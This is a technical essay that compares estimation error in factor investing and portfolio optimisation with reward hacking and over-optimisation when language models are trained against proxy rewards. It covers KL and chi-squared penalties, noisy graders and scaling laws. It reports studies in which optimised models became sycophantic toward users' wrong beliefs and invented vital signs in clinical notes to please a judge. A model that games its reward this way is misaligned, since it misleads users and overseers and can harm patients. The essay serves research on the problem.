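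López de Prado and Zoonekynd chose 26 regressions on the factors in Barra's commercial risk models to illustrate how an estimate's sign can reverse. In the model for India, for example, the estimated effect of residual volatility on the liquidity factor changes from 0.082 to −0.036 when they add market beta, while adjusted R² rises from 0.7% to 7.7%. Only 13 of the 26 results are distinct, because the long-term and short-term versions of each model give identical figures. The regressions show that such reversals occur, but we can't infer from them how often forecasts of share returns have the wrong sign, because they are selected examples and explain one factor by another.

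*Causal Factor Analysis is a Necessary Condition for Investment Efficiency* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2025) claims that without a causal model, investors may buy what they should sell even if they know all means and covariances perfectly. This can't be right for Markowitz's problem, because an investor who knows μ and Σ can compute the efficient portfolio Σ⁻¹μ without a factor model. But according to a summary in CXO Advisory's *Correlation without Cause* (2025), the paper's definition of risk includes a portfolio's exposure to factors as well as its standard deviation.

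The claim makes sense if the investor targets a given exposure to a factor. Suppose the factor's true effect is 0.5 on one share and 1 on another. A confounder affects only the first share, with a coefficient of 1. The confounder and the factor both have unit variance, and their correlation is 0.8. A regression that omits the confounder estimates the first share's exposure to the factor as 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3 and the second's, correctly, as 1. An investor who wants a total exposure of 1 from equal long and short positions therefore buys 3.33 of the first share and shorts 3.33 of the second. The true exposure is 3.33 × (0.5 − 1) = −1.67. Knowing the means and covariances of the two shares would not change these positions, because the exposure target alone determines them.

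So investors need a causal model if they must control exposure to a particular cause, but not if they care only about return and variance. López de Prado (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Causal Factor Investing*, writing that biased coefficients are no concern for investors who build portfolios from predictive models. CFA Institute's *The Factor Mirage* (2025) drops this qualification and says that no portfolio can be efficient without causal factor models. A reply on the same site, *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing*, suggests treating the issue as a layered problem instead of a choice between correlation and causation.

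Rodriguez Dominguez proves that omitting a confounder doesn't always reverse the sign of an estimated effect. If a variable's true effect is β and the omitted confounder contributes −αγ, where γ is now the confounder's effect and not risk aversion, the regression estimates β − αγ. This estimate is too small, but it stays positive as long as αγ is less than β. The result refutes the claim that a misspecified model always gets the sign wrong, but it is consistent with López de Prado and Zoonekynd, who say only that the bias may change the sign.

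### The wrong causal sign can be the right forecast

Rodriguez Dominguez illustrates this with a simulation in which the true effect of an observed variable X on the return is β = 0.2. A hidden variable Z has an effect of 0.7 and a correlation of −0.6 with X, so αγ is 0.42. The simulation weakens this correlation by adding noise to Z at 17 levels, and estimates the effect of X from 200,000 observations at each level. The estimates run from −0.22 with no added noise to −0.15 at the highest noise level.

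The true effect is positive and all 17 estimates in the table are negative, so by the causal standard every one is an inversion. The paper nevertheless presents the table as evidence that the bias shrinks a signal smoothly without inverting it. The estimates had to be negative because αγ is more than twice β. The estimate would turn positive only if the added noise had a standard deviation above about 1.85, and the simulation stops at 0.8.

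Even so, an investor who observes only X should use the negative estimate. When X is 1, Z is −0.6 on average, so the expected return is 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.6 = −0.22. The causal coefficient of +0.2 measures how the return would change if someone raised X while Z stayed the same. An investor choosing among shares doesn't change X and only needs to know what returns tend to accompany it. For this investor, the true score is the expected return given X, so the estimate of −0.22 has the right sign and size.

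This holds only as long as the relationship between X and Z lasts. López de Prado argues that a change in that relationship can make a factor's premium appear to reverse, even though neither variable's own effect has changed. The next table uses the same effects, 0.2 and 0.7, and shows the average profit of investors who take positions equal to their forecasts, ignoring risk.

| Correlation between X and Z | Expected return when X = 1 | Forecast −0.22X | Forecast 0.2X | Forecast 0.2X + 0.7Z |
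|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.22 | 0.048 | −0.044 | 0.362 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.044 | 0.040 | 0.530 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | −0.136 | 0.124 | 0.698 |

The predictive coefficient makes money in the conditions where the investor estimated it and loses money in the other two rows. Using the causal coefficient without Z does the opposite. An investor who identifies Z, measures it before trading and knows both effects does best in every row. That is a practical reason to look for causes, but Rodriguez Dominguez doubts that causal relationships in markets are stable enough to estimate.

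Algorithms that search for causal structure in past returns have yet to show a clear benefit. *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (Muthu, 2026) tested two of them on 99 large US shares from 2007 to 2024. It used hierarchical risk parity, a method that groups related shares and gives less money to riskier groups. Replacing the correlation matrix with a causal graph changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.017 and +0.013 in the main comparison, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The directions of the causal links seemed to help slightly, but Muthu got the same improvement without a graph by removing the market's common movement from the covariances. Hierarchical risk parity uses no return forecasts and takes no short positions, so the study tested only the estimate of risk, not whether causal models would prevent reversed forecasts.

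## What right signs and right order guarantee when a policy is trained

Forecasts with the right signs can lose money in a portfolio because assets are correlated. A policy's possible answers to a prompt behave like uncorrelated assets, so right signs and right order protect a developer better than they protect an investor. This protection holds only if training can change the probability of each answer separately.

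### Answers as uncorrelated assets

Suppose a developer penalises departure from the reference policy with the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. For one prompt, it is

χ² = Σ (π(y) − π_ref(y))² / π_ref(y),

summed over all answers. Write w(y) for the change in an answer's probability, π(y) − π_ref(y), and r̃ for the proxy reward. The developer maximises

Σ w(y) r̃(y) − (γ/2) Σ w(y)² / π_ref(y).

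This is Markowitz's objective. Each answer is an asset with forecast return r̃(y) and variance 1/π_ref(y), and all covariances are zero. The riskiest assets are the answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Probabilities sum to one, so the changes sum to zero and, as for a fully invested portfolio, only differences between scores matter. The solution is

w(y) = π_ref(y) × (r̃(y) − m̃)/γ,

where m̃ is the average proxy reward under the reference policy.

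To find the gain in true reward r, multiply w by r and add up. The result is Cov(r, r̃)/γ, with the covariance taken under the reference policy. Putting w into the formula for χ² gives √χ² = σ̃/γ, where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Eliminating γ leaves

gain in true reward = ρσ√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and ρ is its correlation with the proxy reward. This is the alignment law for portfolios in another notation: √χ² corresponds to the portfolio's standard deviation, σ to the best attainable Sharpe ratio and ρ to the alignment. The earlier figures for signs therefore carry over. If true rewards are normally distributed, a reward model that only marks answers as above or below average gives 80% of the largest possible gain for a given χ².

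The formula holds until some probability reaches zero, because a policy can't give an answer negative probability the way a portfolio can hold a short position. With a chi-squared penalty and a positive ρ, over-optimisation can't start before then. Take three equally likely answers with true rewards of 1, 0.1 and −1.1 and proxy rewards of 1, 3 and −1.1, so that the reward model overrates only the second answer. The correlation is 0.58. As the developer lowers γ, the average true reward rises in proportion to √χ², from 0 to 0.40, when the third answer's probability reaches zero. Further training can only move probability from the first answer to the second, which lowers the average true reward to 0.1.

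### The same law with a KL penalty

For small moves, the KL divergence is about half of χ², so the gain is about ρσ√(2KL). The approximation is good even for fairly large moves in the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, where σ is 0.78 and ρ is 1 because the scores are correct. The formula gives gains of 0.32 at β = 2 and 0.63 at β = 1, compared with actual gains of 0.33 and 0.65.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy's gain in the reward it optimises is exactly β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the reference policy to the new one and one in the opposite direction. At β = 1 in the example, the two are 0.323 and 0.327, which add up to the gain of 0.65. When rewards are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and σ√(2KL) gives the gain exactly at any distance. For rewards whose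 tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves an upper bound on the gain that is also proportional to √KL.

If the true and proxy rewards are jointly normal, the expression ρσ√(2KL) for the gain in average true reward is also exact. Training with a KL penalty of β then raises the average true reward by ρσσ̃/β, and the KL divergence is σ̃²/(2β²). The true reward rises as long as the proxy reward does, so over-optimisation can occur only if the two rewards are not jointly normal.

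These formulas describe the best possible policy, which corresponds to a portfolio on the efficient frontier. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n sampling came close to this limit, while three common training methods, including GRPO, fell well short.

### What a positive correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if ρ is positive under a base policy, which for a language model is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising for the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

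Their main theorem gives a lower bound for any policy that uses only actions the base policy sometimes takes:

true gain/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain/σ̃ − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²].

The reason is that, when both rewards are standardised, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated error. A policy at distance χ² can raise the average error by at most √χ². Subtracting √(1 − ρ²) times this maximum from the proxy gain leaves the part that must come from the true reward.

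The bound is positive if the policy achieves more than a share √(1 − ρ²) of σ̃√χ², the largest proxy gain possible at its distance. With ρ = 0.6, the policy must achieve more than 80%. This threshold is the best possible if we know only the correlation. The true reward and the policy's change are each at an angle to the proxy, and in the worst case the angle between them is the sum of the two, which is more than 90 degrees when the policy is below the threshold. In the example with the overrated answer, a policy that always gives that answer achieves 86% of the largest proxy gain, and the threshold is 81%. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.094, and the actual gain is 0.1.

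Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective, the proxy reward minus σ̃√(1 − ρ²) × √χ². This penalty differs from risk aversion because the attainable proxy gain also grows in proportion to √χ² until a probability reaches zero. Until then, moving the policy further always improves the objective. The penalty stops the policy only after that point, when moving further adds too little proxy reward to offset the added penalty.

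For tasks with many steps, the theorem requires measuring χ² between occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Comparing only the policies' actions can miss large differences. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that saved money by giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers once, the two comparisons are equivalent.

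The next table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
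| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Every proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it without a penalty left the true reward far below its starting level. Positive correlation alone therefore doesn't protect against strong optimisation. The penalties did protect against it, but the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer couldn't identify without access to the true reward. The advantage of χ² over KL is also uncertain. In RLHF it is 0.13, while the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on visited states did best, at −10.24.

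### Three guarantees for the KL-penalised policy

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(ηr̃(y)), where η = 1/β measures the optimisation pressure. Two identities show how the average true reward changes with η. The first gives the total gain over the reference policy:

gain = Cov(r, exp(ηr̃)) / E[exp(ηr̃)],

with the covariance and the average E both taken under the reference policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove it, as do Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The second gives the slope. Raising η changes the logarithm of each probability at the rate r̃(y) minus the current average of r̃, so the average true reward changes at the rate Cov(r, r̃), taken this time under the current policy.

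**A positive correlation makes the true reward rise at first.** At η = 0, the current policy is the reference policy, so a positive correlation there makes the initial slope positive. It doesn't determine what happens at larger η. Shapira and colleagues note that the direction of a change can flip as optimisation pressure grows, because a few rare answers with very high scores dominate. In the three-answer example, suppose the true rewards are 1, −0.1 and −0.9, with the same proxy rewards of 1, 3 and −1.1. The correlation is still positive, but the second answer is now slightly below average. The true reward rises from 0 to 0.11 near η = 0.4, drops below its starting level at about η = 1.1, and approaches −0.1 as η grows further.

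**Right signs: the true reward never drops below its starting level.** Suppose the proxy is sign-correct relative to the reference policy's averages, m for the true reward and m̃ for the proxy. Since r − m averages zero, subtracting a constant from the other factor doesn't change the covariance in the first identity, which equals

E[(r − m) × (exp(ηr̃) − exp(ηm̃))].

Both brackets are positive for an answer with above-average rewards and negative for one with below-average rewards, so every product is at least zero, and so is the gain. The proof works with any other cut-off in place of m̃, as long as the answers with proxy rewards above it are the ones with above-average true rewards. It also works for best-of-n sampling, because that too multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that increases with its score.

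The guarantee doesn't rule out over-optimisation. With the original true rewards of 1, 0.1 and −1.1, all three signs are right.

| η | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 0.97 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 2.71 | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The true reward peaks at 0.22 and then loses more than half of its gain. The second answer is better than the reference policy's average but worse than the average at the peak.

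**Right order: the true reward never falls as pressure rises.** Draw two answers, Y and Y′, independently from the current policy. The slope in the second identity equals half the average of

(r(Y) − r(Y′)) × (r̃(Y) − r̃(Y′)).

If the proxy ranks every pair of answers as the true reward does, this product is never negative, so the slope is never negative either. The argument works at every η because the order of two answers doesn't change as the policy improves, unlike an answer's position relative to the average. With many prompts, the proxy only needs to rank the answers to each prompt correctly, since the best policy treats each prompt separately.

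Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. If a reward preserves the true ranking, the best KL-penalised policy has a higher true reward than the reference policy, provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability and the answers are not all equally good. The slope argument also shows that increasing the optimisation pressure never lowers the true reward.

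The researchers use the theorem to justify training with loss functions that recover the order of rewards but not their sizes, because these losses are less sensitive to mislabelled comparisons. On one dataset, the trained model's answers beat a reference answer 63.3% of the time with such a loss and 60.3% with the standard one. When the researchers flipped 40% of the labels, the figures were 60.7% and 55.5%. So giving up the sizes can be worthwhile when labels are unreliable. But the theory assumes unlimited data, and a real reward model never ranks every pair correctly.

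The rise and fall in the table is a common pattern. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim that for methods such as best-of-n, the true reward either moves in one direction or turns once. They claim this for any bounded true reward, but there are counterexamples. In one, the top 0.001% of answers by proxy score are good, the rest of the top 0.1% are bad, the rest of the top 10% are good, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 95% of the time with 50 draws, 6% of the time with 5,000 and almost always with a million. The claim does hold if the average true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises. A developer who sees the true reward start to fall can't be sure it will keep falling, though in the simplest cases it will.

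### When answers share parameters

All three guarantees assume that training can set each answer's probability separately. Training a language model can't do this, because changing its parameters affects many answers at once.

Take three equally likely answers with true rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 and proxy rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, so the proxy order is right. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(−0.5θ), exp(θ) and exp(−0.5θ). Training can then only shift probability between the second answer and an equal mix of the other two. The second answer has a proxy reward of 0.9 and the mix averages 0.5, so training raises θ, even though the second answer's true reward is only 0.1 and the mix's is 0.5. As θ rises from 0, the expected proxy reward increases from 0.63 towards 0.9 and the expected true reward falls from 0.37 towards 0.1. A KL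 penalty limits the rise in θ, but the true reward still falls at every finite β.

Here the order is right, but the second answer is on the wrong side of the average. Getting both the signs and the order right still doesn't restore the guarantee. If we change the second answer's true reward to 0.6 and make the probabilities proportional to exp(−0.25θ), exp(θ) and exp(−0.75θ), training again raises θ, but the true reward falls from 0.533 to 0.521 before recovering.

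Shared parameters bring back the problem of correlated assets. Suppose a policy multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(θ′f(y)) and rescales them to sum to one, where f(y) lists the answer's features and θ lists the parameters. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately ½θ′Fθ, where F is the covariance matrix of the features under the reference policy. The expected proxy reward rises by approximately θ′ times the covariances between the features and the proxy. Trading this gain against the KL divergence is again Markowitz's problem, with parameters as assets and F in place of Σ, and the features are usually correlated. The alignment is now the correlation between the parts of the two rewards that a linear combination of the features can reproduce. In the first example of this subsection, the full rewards have a correlation of 0.65, but the parts that the single parameter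 can act on have a correlation of −1.

### Ranking gambles takes more than ranking outcomes

A policy assigns probabilities to answers, and the order of the answers doesn't determine how policies rank by expected reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a similar choice between a certain outcome and an even gamble to show how demanding it is to require that a proxy be safe for every possible change of policy. They call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected value of one while lowering that of the other. They prove that, among all policies, this is possible only if the two rewards order every pair of policies identically or if one of them gives all policies the same expected value.

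For answers to a single prompt, a proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward only if it equals a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. The only unhackable errors in size are therefore multiplying every reward by the same positive factor and adding the same constant to every reward, both of which are harmless.

The result is consistent with the guarantee for right order, because it concerns every pair of policies, while the guarantee covers only the sequence of policies that an ideal KL-penalised optimiser passes through. An order-correct proxy ranks some pairs wrongly, but this optimiser never has to choose between them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, but still conclude that learned rewards "are almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The first half of this conclusion follows from their theorem.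 The second half doesn't, because a reward counts as hackable if some harmful change exists, even if training would never find it.

With a finite number of policies, a proxy can be unhackable even if its sizes are wrong. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the proxy assigns 1 to each. It still never ranks a worse choice above a better one, because any two rooms are worth more than any single room. If the third room is worth 3, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the first two, which are worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the third alone. Whether an error in size matters depends on which trade-offs the optimiser faces.

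Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method using only data on which answer people prefer can always find the best model among those that training can reach. In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another slightly improves the style of its answers to two others. The second model wins more comparisons, but the first does far more good. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how much better each answer is.

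In principle, the Bradley-Terry formula infers how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose each. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and also one with dangerous medical advice, in favour of an answer without it, so the formula gives both improvements the same size. They instead asked people to say how much they would pay for the better answer in more than 25,000 pairs. Rewards trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than rewards trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts carry consistent information beyond the choices, although nobody had to pay.

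They also found evidence that training makes such trade-offs. During a run that trained a model directly on comparisons, the overall loss on 100 validation prompts fell, but the loss on 27 of them rose. The loss measures fit to recorded preferences, so we can't tell from it whether these trade-offs were bad.

### Noisy right-or-wrong graders

When a grader marks answers 1 or 0 and makes random mistakes, the average mark has a simple relation to the truth. If the grader passes a share TPR of correct answers and a share FPR of wrong ones, then

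average mark = FPR + J × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), where J = TPR − FPR.

This is the J introduced earlier, known as Youden's index. The average mark is the true reward multiplied by a common factor J and shifted by a constant. If J is positive, the average marks are in the right order and their only errors in size are this scaling and shift, which are harmless, but if J is negative, the order is reversed.

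Rad and colleagues derive the speed of learning under GRPO. If p is the probability of a wrong answer to a prompt and s is the standard deviation of the marks, then with one kind of correct and one kind of wrong answer, p changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/s) × p²(1 − p)².

The sign of J sets the direction of training, and J/s sets its speed. When half of the programs are faulty, training with the earlier grader, which passes 70% of correct programs and 40% of faulty ones, is about 30% as fast as training with a perfect grader.

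The type of grading error also affects how fast p falls. Late in training, p falls with training time t in proportion to 1/t² if the grader never rejects a correct answer, and in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Cutting p by a factor of 100 therefore takes 10 times as long in the first case and 100 times as long in the second.

The next table gives the results of the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues. The model's success rate on validation problems was 12.8% at the start, and they measured it again after 1,410 training steps.

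| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The runs were too short to test whether noisy and perfect graders lead to the same final result. The two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, which Rad and colleagues take as support for their rates of late convergence, but those rates predict the opposite, that the grader that never fails a correct program should do better in the end. The speed formula explains the result early in training. When only 12.8% of programs are correct, passing 70% of the wrong ones makes the marks vary much more, so J/s is 0.68, compared with 1.56 for the grader that fails correct programs.

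With a KL penalty, grader noise affects the final policy as well as the speed of training. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a wrong answer by exp(−J/β). If half of the reference policy's answers are wrong and β is 0.25, the best policy is wrong 1.8% of the time with a perfect grader and 23% of the time with J = 0.3. Because J is a common factor, the developer can correct for it by lowering β.

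Other experiments broadly support the theory for random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports one training sweep over 25 combinations of error rates. Peak average rewards on unit tests were 0.85 to 0.91 wherever J was at least 0.2, 0.82 to 0.84 at J = 0.1, and 0.78 at J = 0. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and peak rewards do not show any later decline.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty graders and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, though they also lower final accuracy under a KL penalty or a fixed training budget. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without noise. The model would have unlearned the reversed questions if each question had its own parameters, but because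 the parameters were shared, what it learned from the majority of questions carried over. Another model in the same study collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J averaged 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that a real model will improve.

Real graders don't make purely random errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested naturally incomplete sets of unit tests, which passed too many wrong programs but still had a positive J. In all three model families, training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed. The theory also predicts that such programs will disappear, but their share clearly declined in only one family and stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long.

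## Scores that are right on average: how optimisation finds the errors

The guarantees for right signs and right order require a reward model to be right about every answer, and no real reward model is. The best one in LMArena's test disagreed with people on a third of hard pairs, and forecasts of share returns do worse. A handful of errors can be enough to remove the guarantees rather than slightly weaken them, because an optimiser that favours high scores also favours items whose scores are too high.

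### One bad answer in a thousand

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse this with two kinds of answer. Good answers are worth 0 and the reward model scores them 0. Bad answers are worth −1, but the reward model gives them a positive score γ. If the reference policy gives a bad answer with probability ε, the best KL-penalised policy at optimisation pressure η gives one with probability

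εe^(ηγ) / (εe^(ηγ) + 1 − ε).

Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad before optimisation and γ is 1. The share of bad answers is then 2% at η = 3, 13% at η = 5 and 96% at η = 10. They become the majority once η exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ, which is 6.9 here. Making bad answers a thousand times rarer only doubles this threshold. To keep their share below 1% at η = 10, fewer than one in two million answers could be bad before optimisation.

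A test on ordinary answers gives little warning, because only 0.2% of random pairs include a bad answer. A test of 1,000 pairs contains about two bad answers on average, and 14% of such tests contain none.

In this model the reward model gets the only comparison wrong, so training does harm from the start. A more realistic reward model ranks most answers correctly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives such an example, in which the overrated answer has a probability of 2%. For a rarer error, suppose that one answer in a thousand is worth −1 but has a score of 2, and that the rest are scored correctly, with half worth 0 and half worth 1. The reward model then correctly ranks 99.6% of pairs of answers with different values, and its scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward.

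| η | 0 | 1 | 2.75 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 23% | 45% | 98% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.98 |
| Average true reward | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.11 | −0.96 |

The true reward rises at first, as it must when the correlation is positive. But it drops below its starting level just after η = 5, which could not happen if every sign were right. Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness, because it returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the n draws is bad. This happens 10% of the time with 100 draws and 63% of the time with 1,000.

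Dandapanthula and colleagues also measured this amplification in language models. In one experiment, a model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and an automatic judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The researchers then computed the best policy for the judge's scores at η = 4 exactly, instead of training it, and this policy chose the wrong answer 37.7% of the time. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the original model left the rate of wrong answers above 33%, because nearly all of those 256 answers were right.

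In the other experiment, the researchers actually trained a small model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Before training, only 1.6% of the model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the untrained model, but a sample of eight would include no such note 88% of the time. After training on the revised judge's scores, 19.8% of the model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, and a stronger model's rating of the notes fell from 0.651 to 0.563.

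### Error maximisation in portfolios

In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Richard Michaud (1989) called mean-variance optimisers "estimation-error maximizers". They put the most money into assets with high forecast returns, low estimated variances and low estimated correlations with other assets. Those are the assets whose estimates are most likely to make them look better than they are.

This happens even if the forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero for any given true return. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. If three projects are each worth 0 and the estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Whoever picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With 100 projects, the expected shortfall is 2.5. Khalaf and colleagues make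 the same point about best-of-n sampling by comparing it to an auction, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

An unbiased score therefore need not be calibrated, meaning right on average across assets with the same forecast. Suppose true expected returns vary across 100 funds with a standard deviation of 2%, and unbiased forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 4%. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of 4.5%, and the highest is typically 11.2 percentage points above the average. That fund's true advantage is on average 2²/(2² + 4²) = 20% of this, or 2.2 points. Because of the curse, the investor expects too much from the fund, but picking it is still better than picking at random.

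Forecast errors do more damage in a portfolio because the forecasts also determine its size. Take 100 uncorrelated assets whose standardised returns (expected excess return divided by standard deviation) are typically 0.1, positive or negative. The best attainable Sharpe ratio is 1. An investor who estimates expected returns by averaging 25 years of data makes a typical error of 1/√25 = 0.2 in each standardised return. The forecasts have the right sign for 65% of the assets, and their alignment with the true returns is 0.1/√(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.45. The investor expects a Sharpe ratio of 2.2 and gets 0.45. Their positions are also much too large, so by the earlier formula 2kρ − k², their utility is −300% of the best attainable, although every forecast is unbiased.

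Best and Grauer (1991), in *On the Sensitivity of Mean-Variance-Efficient Portfolios to Changes in Asset Means*, found that when short positions were banned, a small increase in one asset's expected return could drive half of the assets out of the portfolio while hardly changing the portfolio's own expected return and standard deviation. Chopra and Ziemba (1993), in *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice*, found that for an investor with moderate risk tolerance, errors in expected returns cost about 11 times as much as errors of the same relative size in variances, and more than 20 times as much as errors in covariances.

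Mark Kritzman (2006) argued in *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?* that optimisers are less fragile than critics claim. Small errors cause large shifts in the weights mainly between close substitutes, where it matters little which asset the investor holds. For example, suppose two funds each have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.95. If the investor forecasts 6% for one of them and can't go short, the portfolio changes from an equal split to that fund alone, but the Sharpe ratio falls only from 0.253 to 0.250. If short positions are allowed, the investor buys $1.25 of the fund with the higher forecast for every $0.70 they short of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.220. Kritzman's defence is convincing for small errors and constrained portfolios, but the losses in the earlier examples with correlated shares came from larger errors and unrestricted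 short selling.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

If returns and forecast errors are normally distributed, a portfolio's true expected return keeps rising in proportion to the size of its positions, however noisy the forecasts are. Experiments with reward models found worse results than this.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) without paying people to judge huge numbers of answers. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The true reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

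Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple formulas fit the gain in true reward:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the reward model. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

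Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

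They attribute a and b partly to different kinds of error. Independent noise in the scores produces the optimiser's curse, which makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward and so lowers a. But as we saw earlier, this noise can't make the true reward fall if the noise and the true reward are both normally distributed. They think the fall, and most of b, come from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

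### What later experiments found

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Better validation results don't always lead to a better policy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before giving a score. They consistently beat simpler ones in validation, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers trained a policy on their scores.

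Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n part of Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the highest true reward depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and no policy with a KL divergence of K can gain more than

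σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others. In this simplified model, the policy can do no better than to pick the best of the relevant answers among them.

A logarithm under a square root grows very slowly. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range in the experiment, raises the limit by only 37%. The peak true reward grew roughly this way, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is uncertain, but both fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M. The formula also implies that the KL divergence a developer can usefully allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

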